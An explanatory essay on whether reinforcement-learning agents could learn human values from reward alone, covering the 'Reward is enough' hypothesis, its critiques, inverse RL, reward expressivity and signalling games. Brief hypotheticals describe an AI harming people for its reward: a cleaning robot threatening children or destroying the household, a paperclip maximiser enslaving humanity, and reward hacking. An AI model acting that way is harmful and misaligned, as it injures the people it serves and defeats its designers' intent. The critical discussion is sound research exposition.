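# Whether an AI Can Learn Human Values from Reward Alone

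## What it would mean to learn human values from reward alone

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, tries out actions and learns to repeat those that bring it a higher score, or reward. Some researchers think that an agent pursuing only its own score, in a world where people also act, would come to understand what people do and what matters to them, much as a child does. The textbook chapter *Chapter 13 Reinforcement Learning* quotes the broadest form of this idea, that reward is enough to drive the abilities of an intelligent agent, including social intelligence.

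Before researchers can test whether an AI can learn human values from reward alone, they need to define what the agent receives besides reward and what counts as having learned someone's values.

### Reward, policy and return

The agent's training runs in steps. At each step it receives an observation of its surroundings, picks an action, and gets back a new observation together with a single number, the reward. The rule by which it picks, usually a neural network, is its policy. Training adjusts the policy so that the agent collects as much reward as it can over the long run. The usual measure of the long run is the discounted return:

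G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after that, and γ (the discount rate, between 0 and 1) makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose a household robot is standing in a hall, and its discount factor γ is 0.9. It can straighten the shoes by the door, which gives a reward of 1 and ends the round. Or it can go to the kitchen (reward 0), pick up a cup of tea (0) and set it in front of a woman at the table (2). Straightening the shoes returns 1, while fetching the tea returns 0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 2 = 1.62, so fetching the tea is the better policy. If γ were 0.5, fetching the tea would return only 0.5, and straightening the shoes would be better.

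The robot starts without any of these numbers and has to find them by trial. It must sometimes pass up the shoes, which it already knows are rewarding, or it will never discover the tea. One common way to learn from trials is to keep a running estimate, called the value function, of the return the agent can expect from each situation. After every step, the agent moves the estimate part of the way towards the reward it just received plus the discounted estimate for the next situation. Suppose all estimates start at 0 and each correction closes half the gap. The first delivery raises the estimate for "holding the cup" to 1. On the second trip, the estimate for "in the kitchen" rises to half of 0.9 × 1, or 0.45, and on the third, the estimate for the hall begins to rise too. If the robot keeps fetching tea, the three estimates settle at 2, 1.8 and 1.62.

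The robot's calculations include the woman at the table only as the place where delivering a cup earns a reward of 2, a number someone else chose. If she would rather have coffee, the robot's estimates won't change until the reward does.

### Several players at once

The loop above treats the surroundings as fixed. People have aims of their own and change what they do in response to what others do, so researchers model a world with several agents as a Markov game. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, define one for n players as a tuple:

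⟨S, A₁, …, Aₙ, r₁, …, rₙ, f⟩

S is the set of states the world can be in, and Aᵢ is the set of actions available to player i. The reward function rᵢ takes the current state and everyone's actions and returns a number for player i. The transition function f takes the same inputs and returns the next state (in many versions, a probability for each possible next state). All players act at the same time, and each looks for the policy that maximises its own expected reward given the others' policies. With only one player, the game becomes the single-agent loop.

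The proposal depends on each player having a separate reward function. An agent can see what the others do but not their rewards. Their actions enter its own reward function, though, so it benefits from predicting them. Because people's actions depend on their aims, modeling those aims may be the most efficient way to predict what they will do. If the woman walks to the kitchen when she is thirsty and to the garden when she is restless, a robot that can tell thirst from restlessness will get in her way less often. An agent with no interest in people could learn about them this way. But the robot gains no reward from telling two aims apart if they would lead her to the same move, or if the difference never affects its reward.

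Players who learn together may settle into an equilibrium, a set of policies in which no player can gain by changing only its own. There are often several equilibria. For example, two people who meet in a corridor can pass smoothly if both keep left or both keep right. Both equilibria give the same reward, so which one people use is a convention. A newcomer can learn it only by watching the people who walk there or by trial and error.

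### Two meanings of "value"

The tea robot's value function predicts the robot's own future reward. Human values are what people care about and hold to be right, including the norms they expect others to follow. Although the robot's value function is excellent, it has learned almost nothing about human values.

The two may well be connected in human psychology. The philosopher de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, treats the worth of an outcome to a person as its intrinsic worth plus the difference it makes, in that person's view, to other outcomes the person cares about. His example is Miriam, who wants a flu vaccination because she wants to avoid the flu. Suppose flu is worth −10 to her, staying well is worth 0, and she believes the vaccine cuts her risk from 30 to 10 per cent. Then being vaccinated is worth −1 − (−3) = 2 to her, though she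 finds nothing good in the injection itself. This resembles the robot's calculation, in which the kitchen was worth 1.8 only because tea lay beyond it.

Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, suggests that human values are concepts covering situations in which a person has previously received rewards, and that the person has come to prize these concepts for their own sake. The brain would then store its value function in the feelings attached to concepts. Sotala presents this as a preliminary definition, not yet specific enough to make new predictions. Even if it is right, it ties human values to human rewards, such as food, pain and the pull of moral intuitions. A robot's value function predicts a different reward, one that a programmer chose. There is therefore no reason to expect people and robots to care about the same things just because they learn by similar mathematics.

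Inferring values directly from choices is also unreliable. Sotala describes a task in which children see a tray with five treats and a tray with two, and get the tray they did *not* point at. Three-year-olds often point at the tray with five, even though they understand the rule. A program that recorded only the choice and its result would classify them as preferring fewer treats.

### Predicting, grasping, complying, caring

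Somebody who has "learned another person's values" may be able to predict what that person does, understand what they want, comply with it, or care about it. Suppose a tenant plays music in the evenings, and a neighbour starts knocking on the wall at ten o'clock. Within a week the tenant can predict the knocking to the minute but believes it comes from the heating pipes, and so doesn't understand what it means. Then someone mentions that the neighbour has a baby. The tenant now understands that the knocking is a request for quiet, but doesn't comply and turns the music up. After the landlord threatens a fine, the tenant stops the music at ten, but starts it again the week the landlord goes abroad, having complied without caring. A tenant who cared would keep the volume down even without a landlord, and might also put off some drilling on an afternoon when the baby was asleep, though no rule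 required it.

The four do not strictly build on one another. A tenant can obey the ten o'clock rule without knowing its purpose, and one who cares a great deal about the baby can still guess its nap times wrong.

Predicting people's behavior and grasping their aims also call for different evidence. Counting correct forecasts in familiar conditions is enough to test prediction, whereas a grasp of people's aims becomes apparent when conditions change. De Font-Reaulx imagines a shopper, Ben, who takes a can of anchovies from a shelf. Ben may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have misread the label. Both accounts predict that he takes the can, and their predictions differ only when somebody points out the label. An observer who grasps people's aims can also draw conclusions about situations far from any they have observed. De Font-Reaulx is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, a complete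 stranger, would not want a scorpion in the bedroom, because a scorpion threatens health, which people generally value.

Compliance can be measured by how often the agent breaks a norm while somebody enforces it. Caring is the hardest to establish, because it visibly affects behaviour only when good behaviour is no longer rewarded or the reward favours bad behaviour.

The difference between understanding human values and caring about them matters most for the proposal, and AI safety researchers have long discussed it. *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, a 2023 forum post, argues that the language model GPT-4 could already tell good outcomes from bad ones about as well as an ordinary person, but explicitly does not conclude that GPT-4 cared about achieving the good ones. The post quotes a 2017 research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which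 makes the same point about humans, who can understand the process that made them without feeling any duty to its goal. For example, learning that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction does not turn people against contraceptives.

Psychology offers a possible human case, though it is disputed and less well established than the contraceptive example. *Rational, emotional, or both?*, a study of psychopathy and moral decisions, suggests as one explanation for mixed findings that psychopathic people can tell right from wrong but lack the motivation to act on it. *Beyond Trolleyology* reports that researchers disagree over whether such people differ in their understanding of what society considers wrong or only in their personal standards. It cites a study of American online workers that suggests both play a part.

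### Three readings of "reward alone"

The meaning of "reward alone" depends on where humans enter an agent's training. On the strictest reading, they don't enter it at all. The agent trains by self-play, with or against copies of itself, and never sees a person or a record of what people did. This is enough for some games. Bakhtin and colleagues note that in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, such as chess and Go, sound self-play methods converge on a strategy that, in a balanced game, does not lose on average to any opponent. This guarantee does not hold when agents must cooperate, even with unlimited computing power, because there may be arbitrarily many workable conventions and people use only a few of them. Language is their clearest example, since agents that started from scratch with an open channel for messages would almost certainly not arrive at English.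 The same argument applies to any norm that people could have settled differently. An agent trained without humans could discover, at most, what any group of cooperating learners would discover.

On a looser reading, the world includes people as other players with their own rewards, while the agent's reward comes from elsewhere, such as the score of a game. The agent can watch these people, so it at least has a chance to learn their conventions. The proposal is about this arrangement, so an agent's failure to learn human values in a world without humans would not refute it, though success there would be the strongest support it could get.

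On the loosest reading of "reward alone", people give the rewards themselves, through praise or ratings. Each reward then reflects a human judgement, so the agent gradually receives the information it would otherwise have to work out.

Experimenters often add further help, such as recordings to imitate, a built-in reward for another's wellbeing, or a network already trained on a great deal of human text. This help is legitimate, but whatever the agent learns is then partly due to it. How much help of this kind a child starts with is a separate question.

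### Methods that aim at human goals directly

Under the reward-alone proposal, a program learns about people as a by-product of earning reward, whereas in inverse reinforcement learning that is its task. The program takes a record of someone's behaviour, assumes that the behaviour is close to optimal, and works out what reward function it would maximise. The designer has therefore built in the assumption that there is a goal behind the behaviour. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduced a version that builds in more. It is a Markov game in which a human and a robot both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows at first what that reward is. The designer writes a formal counterpart of caring into the robot's reward and leaves the robot to learn the details. Under the reward-alone proposal, both the knowledge and the caring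 have to come from a reward that need not be defined in terms of anyone's interests.

The cooperative version answers two flaws that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find in the plain one. First, a robot that adopted a person's inferred reward function as its own would try to get coffee for itself after watching the person drink it at breakfast. Second, the plain version assumes that the person behaves optimally, which rules out actions chosen to teach the robot. In one of their examples, a human makes two items, any mix of paperclips and staples, and then a robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose each paperclip is worth 0.49 to the human and each staple 0.51. Someone working alone would make two staples, worth 1.02. But a robot that took this for plain optimal behaviour would conclude that staples matter far more and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the human makes one of each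 instead, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human gives up 0.02 on their own items and gains 4.1 on the robot's, because the robot learns more from this choice than from the one that would be best for someone working alone.

De Font-Reaulx also objects that inverse reinforcement learning confuses what people find rewarding with what they value as a means. A program that watched Miriam at the clinic might infer that she enjoys being vaccinated, and would then have no way to learn that she wants to avoid the flu.

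Both approaches are still in use. In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026) inferred a reward for a language model from 4,000 model-written sample answers, using eight features they chose in advance, such as helpfulness and length. A model that first imitated the samples and then trained on the inferred reward beat the original model in 85.8 per cent of the comparisons that had a clear winner, compared with 79.0 per cent for imitation alone. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) presents efficient learning methods for the cooperative games, which are now called assistance games.

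*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test so far of how a reward-maximising assistant copes with a hidden human goal. The assistant helps a player build a house in a version of the game Minecraft without seeing the plan, which could be any of more than 10⁴⁰⁰. Both receive a reward of 1 for each correct block and −1 for each wrong one. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm mostly learned to leave the blocks alone, because early guesses were usually wrong, and even its best variant built only about 7 per cent of the house. A system that learned to predict the player's actions and the rewards separately, and then planned with those predictions, built 27 per cent. It cut the simulated player's work from about 200 actions to 158, and also reduced the number of actions that real players needed. The failure was limited to one algorithm in one game, and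 the successful system had the help of training alongside a model of human behaviour, which Laidlaw and colleagues had built by imitation learning from recordings of people playing.

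## The hypothesis that reward is enough

The fullest case for learning from reward is *Reward is enough* (2021), by David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton, who all worked at the AI company DeepMind at the time. Sutton also co-wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning. The four researchers propose that all the abilities that make up intelligence, including social intelligence, can be explained as ways of collecting as much reward as possible. If they are right, an agent with no objective concerning people would still learn to understand them wherever doing so increased its reward.

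### From rich environments to abilities

Researchers have usually given each ability its own objective. They train a vision system to label objects and a language model to predict the next word, and they have often treated social intelligence as the search for an equilibrium in a game. Silver and colleagues propose that a single objective, maximising reward, can produce all of these abilities. They start from the computer scientist John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals, and they represent a goal as a reward to accumulate. They argue that the natural world is so complicated that no agent can accumulate much reward there without perceiving, remembering, planning and dealing with others. They conclude that an agent that maximises reward in such a world must have these abilities, even if nobody trained it for each one separately.

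"Reward is enough" first gives the example of a squirrel whose only reward is relief from hunger. The squirrel has to tell good nuts from bad, handle them, choose where to bury them and remember the places. It also has to bluff about those places so that nobody steals the nuts. The second example is a kitchen robot rewarded for cleanliness, which a person judges by occasional inspection. The robot must recognise dirty utensils and pick them up. It also needs enough language to predict a mess from what people are saying, and enough social skill to get young children to make less mess.

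AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess), is the example backed by results. Earlier Go researchers had worked on openings, local tactics and endgames separately and had trouble combining them. AlphaZero's reward was 0 at every move until the last, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. It learned all these skills together from that reward, including new opening sequences and a habit of playing safe when ahead. In chess, the same algorithm learned about king safety and piece mobility.

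Silver and colleagues expect the abilities associated with intelligence to appear as by-products of almost any reward. This is a much stronger claim than that a designer can obtain almost any behaviour by rewarding exactly that behaviour. They imagine an agent that gets +1 each time it collects a round pebble. To collect as many as possible, it may have to learn how tides move pebbles, use vehicles, quarry stone, persuade people to help and perhaps build a corporation. They suggest that the path to general intelligence may be "quite robust to the choice of reward signal".

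So far this concerns only what reward-maximising behaviour would look like, not whether a learner could find it. On the second question, "Reward is Enough" conjectures that powerful agents that learn by trial and error in complex environments will acquire these abilities in practice.

### People as part of the environment

A Markov game gives every player a reward. Silver and colleagues instead take the standpoint of one agent and treat other people as part of its environment, which it observes and affects. An agent that can anticipate and influence what people do will usually collect more reward, so in a world that contains people, reward maximisation should produce social intelligence, which they define as the ability to understand other agents and interact effectively with them. They treat a person who adapts to the agent's past behaviour like a jammed door that opens only on the nth attempt,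 since both respond according to what the agent has already done.

One advantage of this standpoint over looking for an equilibrium is that the agent can profit from other players' habits. Suppose somebody playing rock-paper-scissors for a pound a round chooses rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. The equilibrium strategy, which is to choose each of the three with equal probability, wins nothing on average. An agent that has learned the other player's habit and always plays paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, gaining an average of 25 pence a round at that player's expense.

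The same argument applies to language. Silver and colleagues treat an utterance as an action that changes what somebody else thinks and does. An agent that understands a warning can avoid harm, and one that can negotiate can get food. They also mention a salesperson who tailors language to make sales and a politician who tailors it to win votes. Both need to understand well what their audience wants, even if they don't intend to provide it.

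Silver and colleagues come closest to the comparison with a child when they discuss imitation. Standard imitation learning gives the program a record of a teacher's actions, whereas a baby watching its mother has to work out how her body corresponds to its own, and whether to copy her movements or her choice of food. It sees only part of what she does, so it can infer her goals only imperfectly, sometimes in hindsight. Some of the people it watches will also behave in ways it should avoid. Silver and colleagues speculate that reward could drive all of this learning, though on their account "should avoid" can only mean that copying the behaviour would reduce the learner's reward.

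The argument therefore gives a reason to expect an agent to predict people and, where their aims affect its reward, to understand those aims. It gives a reason to expect the agent to follow norms only where breaking them would reduce its reward, and no reason to expect it to care about people. For example, the kitchen robot must know what children like and fear to get them to make less mess. It could keep them out of the kitchen with a game in the garden or with a threat that leaves them in tears, and it would get the same reward either way because the floor would be equally clean.

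The supposed robustness to the choice of reward makes this worse. If hunger, cleanliness and pebbles would all lead to social intelligence, then an observer can learn almost nothing about what an agent is pursuing from its social intelligence. Silver and colleagues allow people to give the reward, for instance by a thumbs-up, but then the values come from those people. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) raises the more general question of where reward objectives come from; in AI research, the engineer provides them.

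Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, doubts that the kitchen robot would need any social skills. It could maximise cleanliness by destroying every source of mess: the utensils, the pets, the children and their parents. A designer can write rules against this or build them into the reward, but then a person has specified what is forbidden and must check it again whenever a new pet or child joins the household. Glukhov considers it absurd to expect a robot to learn by trial and error that it must not kill.

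This is a good objection to the word "must" in the original argument. An agent needs an ability only if it has no easier way to get the reward, so it won't necessarily learn about people just because they are present. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, point out that the pebble collector closely resembles the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine enslaves humanity and consumes all available resources to make paperclips. They are concerned that Silver and colleagues call for general AI without acknowledging safety.

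### Is it true by definition?

If intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, and achieving a goal means collecting reward, then a good reward-maximiser is intelligent by definition, and the hypothesis explains very little. In *Can reinforcement learning learn itself?*, Alexander adds that the conjecture would be trivially true if human beings were literally reinforcement learning agents, and gives reasons to doubt that they are. For instance, Silver and colleagues count an agent's body as part of its environment, and the body includes the brain, so the human "agent" would have to be something separate from both body and brain.

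The forum post *Reward Is Not Enough* makes the charge more precise by separating two senses of "reward". In the first, reward is evolution favouring whatever helped animals to reproduce over generations, and this was trivially enough to produce perception and language. The second sense covers what an animal learns from its own rewards during its life. The post judges the claims mostly false in this second sense, because brains also learn in other ways.

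The post's best example concerns wishful thinking. Suppose the brain of a man called Ned adjusted every part of itself to make bad experiences rarer. While camping in the outback, Ned hears scuttling, opens his eyes and sees a huge spider running towards him. Afterwards he is less keen on camping there, which is sensible. But he is also less likely to open his eyes when he hears scuttling, and his visual system is less likely to classify a moving black shape as a spider. According to the post, brains avoid this by training much of perception on prediction instead of reward.

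An agent that learned about people from reward alone might fail in the same way, by no longer noticing disapproval instead of changing the behavior that causes it. The house-building assistant that Laidlaw and colleagues trained did best when it learned to predict the player as a separate task.

The post also anticipates the reply that a system with several kinds of learning inside it is still a reinforcement learning agent, only a more sophisticated one. Silver and colleagues do allow an agent to learn to predict what it will observe and to plan with those predictions. The reply works, but it makes the title less bold, because reward is then enough as the purpose of learning, while the agent may need much else in order to learn. Silver and colleagues still expect abilities to emerge from nearly any reward in a rich world, and this claim is not a tautology, because it could turn out to be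 false.

### Time and built-in help

Silver and colleagues give no theoretical guarantee of sample efficiency, meaning how much experience an agent needs before it behaves well. They grant that someone could construct environments where learning fails. Alexander imagines an agent that must learn to answer arithmetic questions in English, starting by producing random characters. It takes millions of turns to produce a right answer by luck, and billions more to learn how the task works.

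Persuasion would be even harder. Suppose the pebble collector knows 1,000 words and says ten at random. There are 10³⁰ possible ten-word sequences. Even if 10¹⁸ of them would persuade someone to fetch a pebble, the agent would need about 10¹² attempts on average, or about 32,000 years at one attempt per second.

No serious method relies on blind luck this much. Silver and colleagues answer that an agent can learn from much more of its experience than the reward itself. A value function gives the agent earlier signs of a distant reward, as when the tea robot's estimates spread back from the table to the hall. Predictions let the agent plan, and watching others shows it what works. Watching is probably the most important of these for learning about people, since an agent that learns to persuade by listening to people persuade each other also picks up some of their conventions. Silver and colleagues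 accept that the remaining difficulty is a challenge for the field.

AlphaZero also learned from reward only how to choose among possibilities that its designers had already laid out. They supplied the rules, a representation of the board and a procedure for searching ahead, and they had the program play against itself. It never had to discover that it was playing a game, that players take turns, or what counts as a move.

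In a similar earlier case, Rumelhart and McClelland trained a network in 1986 to form English past tenses, apparently by general-purpose learning. Two years later Lachter and Bever showed that the scheme chosen to encode the sounds of words already contained the information the network needed.

AlphaZero did master three games with one algorithm, so much of the help it received was not specific to any of them. Silver and colleagues also allow for innate knowledge. A newborn gazelle may have to run from a lion before it has had any chance to learn about lions, so evolution must have provided what it knows. For an artificial agent, the designer has to provide this knowledge. If understanding people requires such innate knowledge, an agent cannot have learned that knowledge from its own reward. We can only find out how much innate knowledge is necessary by studying actual learners.

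### Can one number carry several values?

Silver and colleagues distinguish their hypothesis from Sutton's older reward hypothesis, which holds that any goal can be expressed as maximizing the expected total of a single number, the reward, that the agent receives at each step. Their own hypothesis is about which abilities arise when an agent pursues any such goal.

An agent might understand a human value even if no reward function could express it. But choosing the right reward can make an agent comply with human values, or care about them, only if something like the reward hypothesis is true.

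Vamplew and colleagues think a single number is unsuitable as a reward. Silver and colleagues had written that such a number can represent weighted combinations of objectives, but maximizing a weighted sum rules out some reasonable compromises. Suppose a robot has one hour to help two flatmates, Ann and Ben. Spending the whole hour on one of them is worth 10 to that person and 0 to the other. Dividing it is worth only 4 to each, because switching takes time. If Ann's benefit has weight w and Ben's has weight 1 − w, helping only Ann scores 10w, helping only Ben scores 10(1 − w), and dividing the hour scores 4. Whatever w is, one of the first two scores is at least 5, so the robot never divides the hour, though many people would think that fairest.

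A designer could avoid this problem with a different formula, such as rewarding the benefit of whichever flatmate gains less. But if a child's safety takes strict priority over cleanliness, so that no amount of cleanliness makes up for the slightest loss of safety, and both can vary by any amount, then no formula that gives each outcome a single number can represent the ranking.

Vamplew and colleagues would give the agent a separate reward for each objective, so that people can see the trade-offs and change them later. They also doubt that animals have a single reward. Food is more rewarding when an animal is hungry, and water when it is thirsty. Dopamine is the obvious candidate for a common signal in the brain, but it seems to mark the difference between expected and actual reward across many different drives.

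Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, found a different limit, and Singh and Precup are among the co-authors. A Markov reward depends only on the present situation and action, never on what went before. Abel and colleagues prove that some tasks have no such reward. A domestic version of one of their examples has a robot handing a piece of fruit to Mia and then one to Tom. The designer wants the children to get different fruit and does not mind who gets which. Let the reward be a for giving Mia an apple and p for giving her a pear, and b and q for giving Tom an apple and a pear. Both acceptable policies must earn the same total, M, and nothing may earn more:

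a + q = p + b = M

Now add up the totals for the two unacceptable policies, two apples and two pears:

(a + b) + (p + q) = (a + q) + (p + b) = 2M

Neither can exceed M, so both must equal M. Therefore, if a reward makes the two good policies optimal, the two bad ones are optimal too.

The designer can easily fix this by including what Mia received in the robot's description of the situation and rewarding the robot for giving Tom the other fruit. In general, though, the designer has to know which parts of the past matter. Another of the inexpressible tasks is to keep moving in the same direction across a grid, whichever direction that is. This task is similar in form to a convention.

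Abel and colleagues also drew sets of acceptable policies at random in small environments, and under nearly all the conditions they tried, some of the sets had no suitable reward. They give an efficient procedure that finds a reward whenever one exists. Even when each environment has a reward that works, there may be no single reward that works in all of them, so the designer needs to know which environment the agent will be in. Rewards with multiple components can express more than single-number rewards. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that for any set of deterministic policies, some such reward characterises it.

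Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly what preferences must be like for a Markov reward to express them. Four of their five conditions are the classical axioms of rational choice:

- Completeness: the preferences compare every pair of prospects, even if only to find them equally good.
- Transitivity: they contain no cycles.
- Independence: if A is better than B, it stays better when both are mixed with the same chance of some third prospect.
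- Continuity: if A is better than B and B better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

The fifth condition, which is new, concerns time. It ensures that the utility u of a whole history breaks up into steps:

u(t · h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

Here t is the first step and h is everything after it. The reward for that step is r(t), and γ(t) is a discount that may differ from step to step. Bowling and colleagues prove that the reward hypothesis, as they interpret it, holds if and only if the preferences meet all five conditions.

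The fruit task violates the fifth condition, and an absolute priority for safety violates continuity. Independence rules out another familiar kind of norm, which is to do as much as possible while keeping some risk within a limit. Suppose a cleaning robot's average risk of breaking a vase must not exceed 1 per cent. A careful plan cleans five rooms at no risk, and a hasty one cleans nine at a risk of 2 per cent, so the robot must choose the careful plan. Now suppose the robot first tosses a coin and does nothing if it lands tails. The hasty plan's risk falls to 1 per cent, which is allowed, and it cleans 4.5 rooms on average, compared with 2.5 for the careful plan. The robot now prefers the hasty plan, which violates independence because the coin toss changes both plans in the same way.

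Bowling and colleagues conclude that goals in the form of limits do not always fit their notion of "goals and purposes". Someone who thinks people hold values in this form could equally conclude that the axioms are too strict. Bowling and colleagues also point out that people may express goals rationally but pursue them irrationally, so human inconsistency alone does not refute the reward hypothesis.

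Even if a suitable reward exists, someone has to find it. Vamplew and colleagues note that designers often get rewards wrong in quite simple systems, which leads to reward hacking, where an agent scores well in a way the designer did not want.

### Later versions of the claim

Slides for a winter 2025 lecture at McGill University, where Precup is a professor, are titled *Reward is Enough*, with the words "Maybe better: Interaction + Goals are enough" below. This alternative makes the role of the environment clearer than the original title does. The slides present the 2021 paper as a thought experiment. According to them, the natural world is rich enough for the hypothesis, and some simulated worlds may be, but most of the environments that researchers use are not. That makes the hypothesis hard to refute, since its defenders can attribute a failure in any simulated world to that world not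 being rich enough.

In 2025 Silver and Sutton also published a plan for agents that learn mainly from their own experience, and each has since started a company. Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 and aims to reach superintelligence through reinforcement learning (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders’*). Sutton left the programmer John Carmack's company, Keen, in July (Constantin, 2026, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*). He founded his new company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed.

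Sutton has recently allowed a larger role for prior knowledge than the title of the 2021 paper suggests. In an interview for Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he called learning and having a goal central parts of the mind, and said that there is nothing wrong with prior knowledge as long as the agent keeps learning. One reason he gave for continued learning is that the world is far more complex than any agent, because it contains many other agents, and what is going on in their minds matters to us. He does not believe an agent could ever learn what is in those minds from synthetic data.

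## Signalling games, where signals gain meaning from reward

Silver and colleagues treat an utterance as an action that brings reward through its effect on somebody else. The philosopher David Lewis described the simplest game of this kind in 1969. Mathematicians have since shown that two players who begin with meaningless signals and learn only from reward often end up with a working code.

Suppose a lookout on a roof can see whether a delivery has arrived at the front door or the back. The cook downstairs can see neither door, but the kitchen has a lamp that the lookout can turn red or blue. The cook looks at the lamp and goes to one of the doors. If the delivery is there, both get a reward of 1, and otherwise both get 0. In Lewis's terms, the delivery's location is the state of the world, the lamp's colour is the signal, and the cook's trip to one of the doors is the act.

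Using red for front and blue for back works perfectly, and so does the reverse. Lewis called a perfect code a signalling system. But the game also has equilibria in which the lamp is useless. If the lookout picks colours at random and the cook ignores the lamp, neither gains anything by being the only one to treat the colours as a signal.

Skyrms (2008), in *Signals*, connects the game with an ancient dispute about names. Democritus held that they are conventional and arose by chance, while others thought at least some had their meaning by nature. Skyrms asks whether players with no shared language and very little intelligence could arrive at a code by trial and error.

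### The urn model

The standard model of this learning uses urns. The lookout has one urn for each door, and each urn starts with one red ball and one blue. The cook has one urn for each lamp colour, and each starts with one ball marked "front" and one marked "back". When a delivery comes to the front, the lookout draws a ball at random from the front urn and lights the lamp in that colour. The cook draws a ball at random from the urn for that colour and goes to the door marked on the ball. Both then put their balls back. If the cook chose the right door, each player adds another ball of the same kind to the urn they drew from. If the cook chose the wrong door, the urns stay as they were.

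At first every urn is evenly balanced, so the cook goes to the right door half the time. Suppose the first success comes with a front delivery and a red lamp. The front urn now holds two red balls and one blue, and the red urn holds two "front" balls and one "back". The chances of success on the next delivery are:

Front: (2/3 × 2/3) + (1/3 × 1/2) = 11/18

Back: (1/2 × 1/3) + (1/2 × 1/2) = 5/12

The average success rate is 37/72, or about 51.4 per cent. The players have become worse at back deliveries, because a red lamp now tends to send the cook to the front. But their next success with a back delivery is more likely to come from blue (probability 1/4) than red (1/6). A blue success would raise the overall rate to 5/9, while a red one would return it to 1/2, because red would then have worked equally well for both doors.

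Argiento, Pemantle and colleagues (2009), in *Learning to signal*, derive a general expression for the chance of success. Let the front urn hold a red balls and b blue ones, and the back urn c red and d blue. Every success adds matching balls on both sides, so the cook's urns always mirror the lookout's, and the chance of success is:

1/2 + (ad − bc)² / [2(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)]

With a = 2 and the rest equal to 1, this gives 1/2 + 1/72 = 37/72, as before. The second term is never negative, so the players never do worse than chance. It is zero only when red is equally common in both of the lookout's urns, in which case the lamp carries no information about the door.

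Argiento and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, the share of successful plays approaches 1 as the game goes on. The players reach each of the two perfect codes with probability 1/2. The useless equilibria are unstable because the random draws keep producing slight associations between the lamp and the door, which then tend to grow. The theorem covers two equally likely states, two signals and two acts, with each state independent of the last. The players need not start with one ball of each kind, but other starting contents can make one code more likely than the other.

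Convergence can be slow. In *Numerical Simulations of the Lewis Signaling Game*, Barrett (2006) ran the game 1,000 times, with a million plays in each run. The success rate was typically above 99.9 per cent, but in three runs it was still below 80 per cent.

By then a red lamp means that the delivery is at the front, at least for these two players. The lookout almost never lights it when the delivery is elsewhere, and the cook acts as if able to see the door. Nobody told either of them what red means, and they needn't know that they are communicating. The modeller did supply a good deal, including a short list of states, a set of signals and an act to suit each state. Because the modeller also gave both players the same reward, a cook who cared about the lookout would behave exactly like one who cared only about the cook's own reward, so the game can't provide evidence of caring.

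### More states and unequal odds

The guarantee fails once there are three states. If a side door and a green lamp are added, the lookout may settle into lighting red for both front and back, and either blue or green for the side. The cook then guesses between front and back on seeing red, and goes to the side on seeing blue or green. If the three doors are equally common, the two succeed in two-thirds of plays.

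*The Role of Forgetting in the Evolution and Learning of Language* (Barrett and Zollman, 2008) explains why players get stuck here. If the lookout alone started using blue for the back door, the cook would go to the side door instead, and the overall success rate would fall to 1/2. The cook can't gain by changing alone either. This is a partial pooling equilibrium, in which one signal is used for several states while another state has more than one signal.

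Argiento and colleagues had left open whether the urn players could really settle on an imperfect code or only appeared to because they learned so slowly. In *Reinforcement learning in signaling game*, Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès (2011) prove that the players have a positive probability of settling on one when there are three or more states and equally many signals. Hu and colleagues also prove that, for any number of states and signals, the expected reward rises on average and converges. In Barrett's simulations with equally likely states, 9.6 per cent of runs with three states and three signals were still well short of perfect signalling after a million plays, as were 21.9 per cent with four of each and 59.4 per cent with eight. All the runs did better than chance.

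Unequal probabilities do more damage. Barrett ran the three-state game 100 times for each of these distributions:

| Probabilities of the three states | Runs that reached a perfect code |
|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 92% |
| 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 | 69% |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.5 | 42% |
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 12% |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 0% |

With the most uneven distribution, 37 of the 100 runs had a success rate of 80 per cent, which the cook could get by ignoring the lamp and always going to the busiest door. Argiento and colleagues saw the same outcome in some simulations with only two states, though they give no rates. Missing a rare state reduces the average reward only slightly, so learning a signal for it adds little. Even if only medicines came to the side door, missing one would lose a single point unless somebody raised the reward.

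People have similar trouble. *David Lewis in the Lab* (2015) reports experiments in which people quickly formed signalling conventions, but did so less often when there were three states or when some states were more likely than others.

Better learning rules remove most of these failures. When Barrett had the players remove a ball after each failure as well as add one after each success, the share of four-state runs that reached a good code rose from 78.1 to 99.2 per cent. When they removed two balls after each failure, the share fell to 76.0 per cent. Extra signals also helped: with three states, adding a fourth signal cut the failure rate from 12 to 1.5 per cent.

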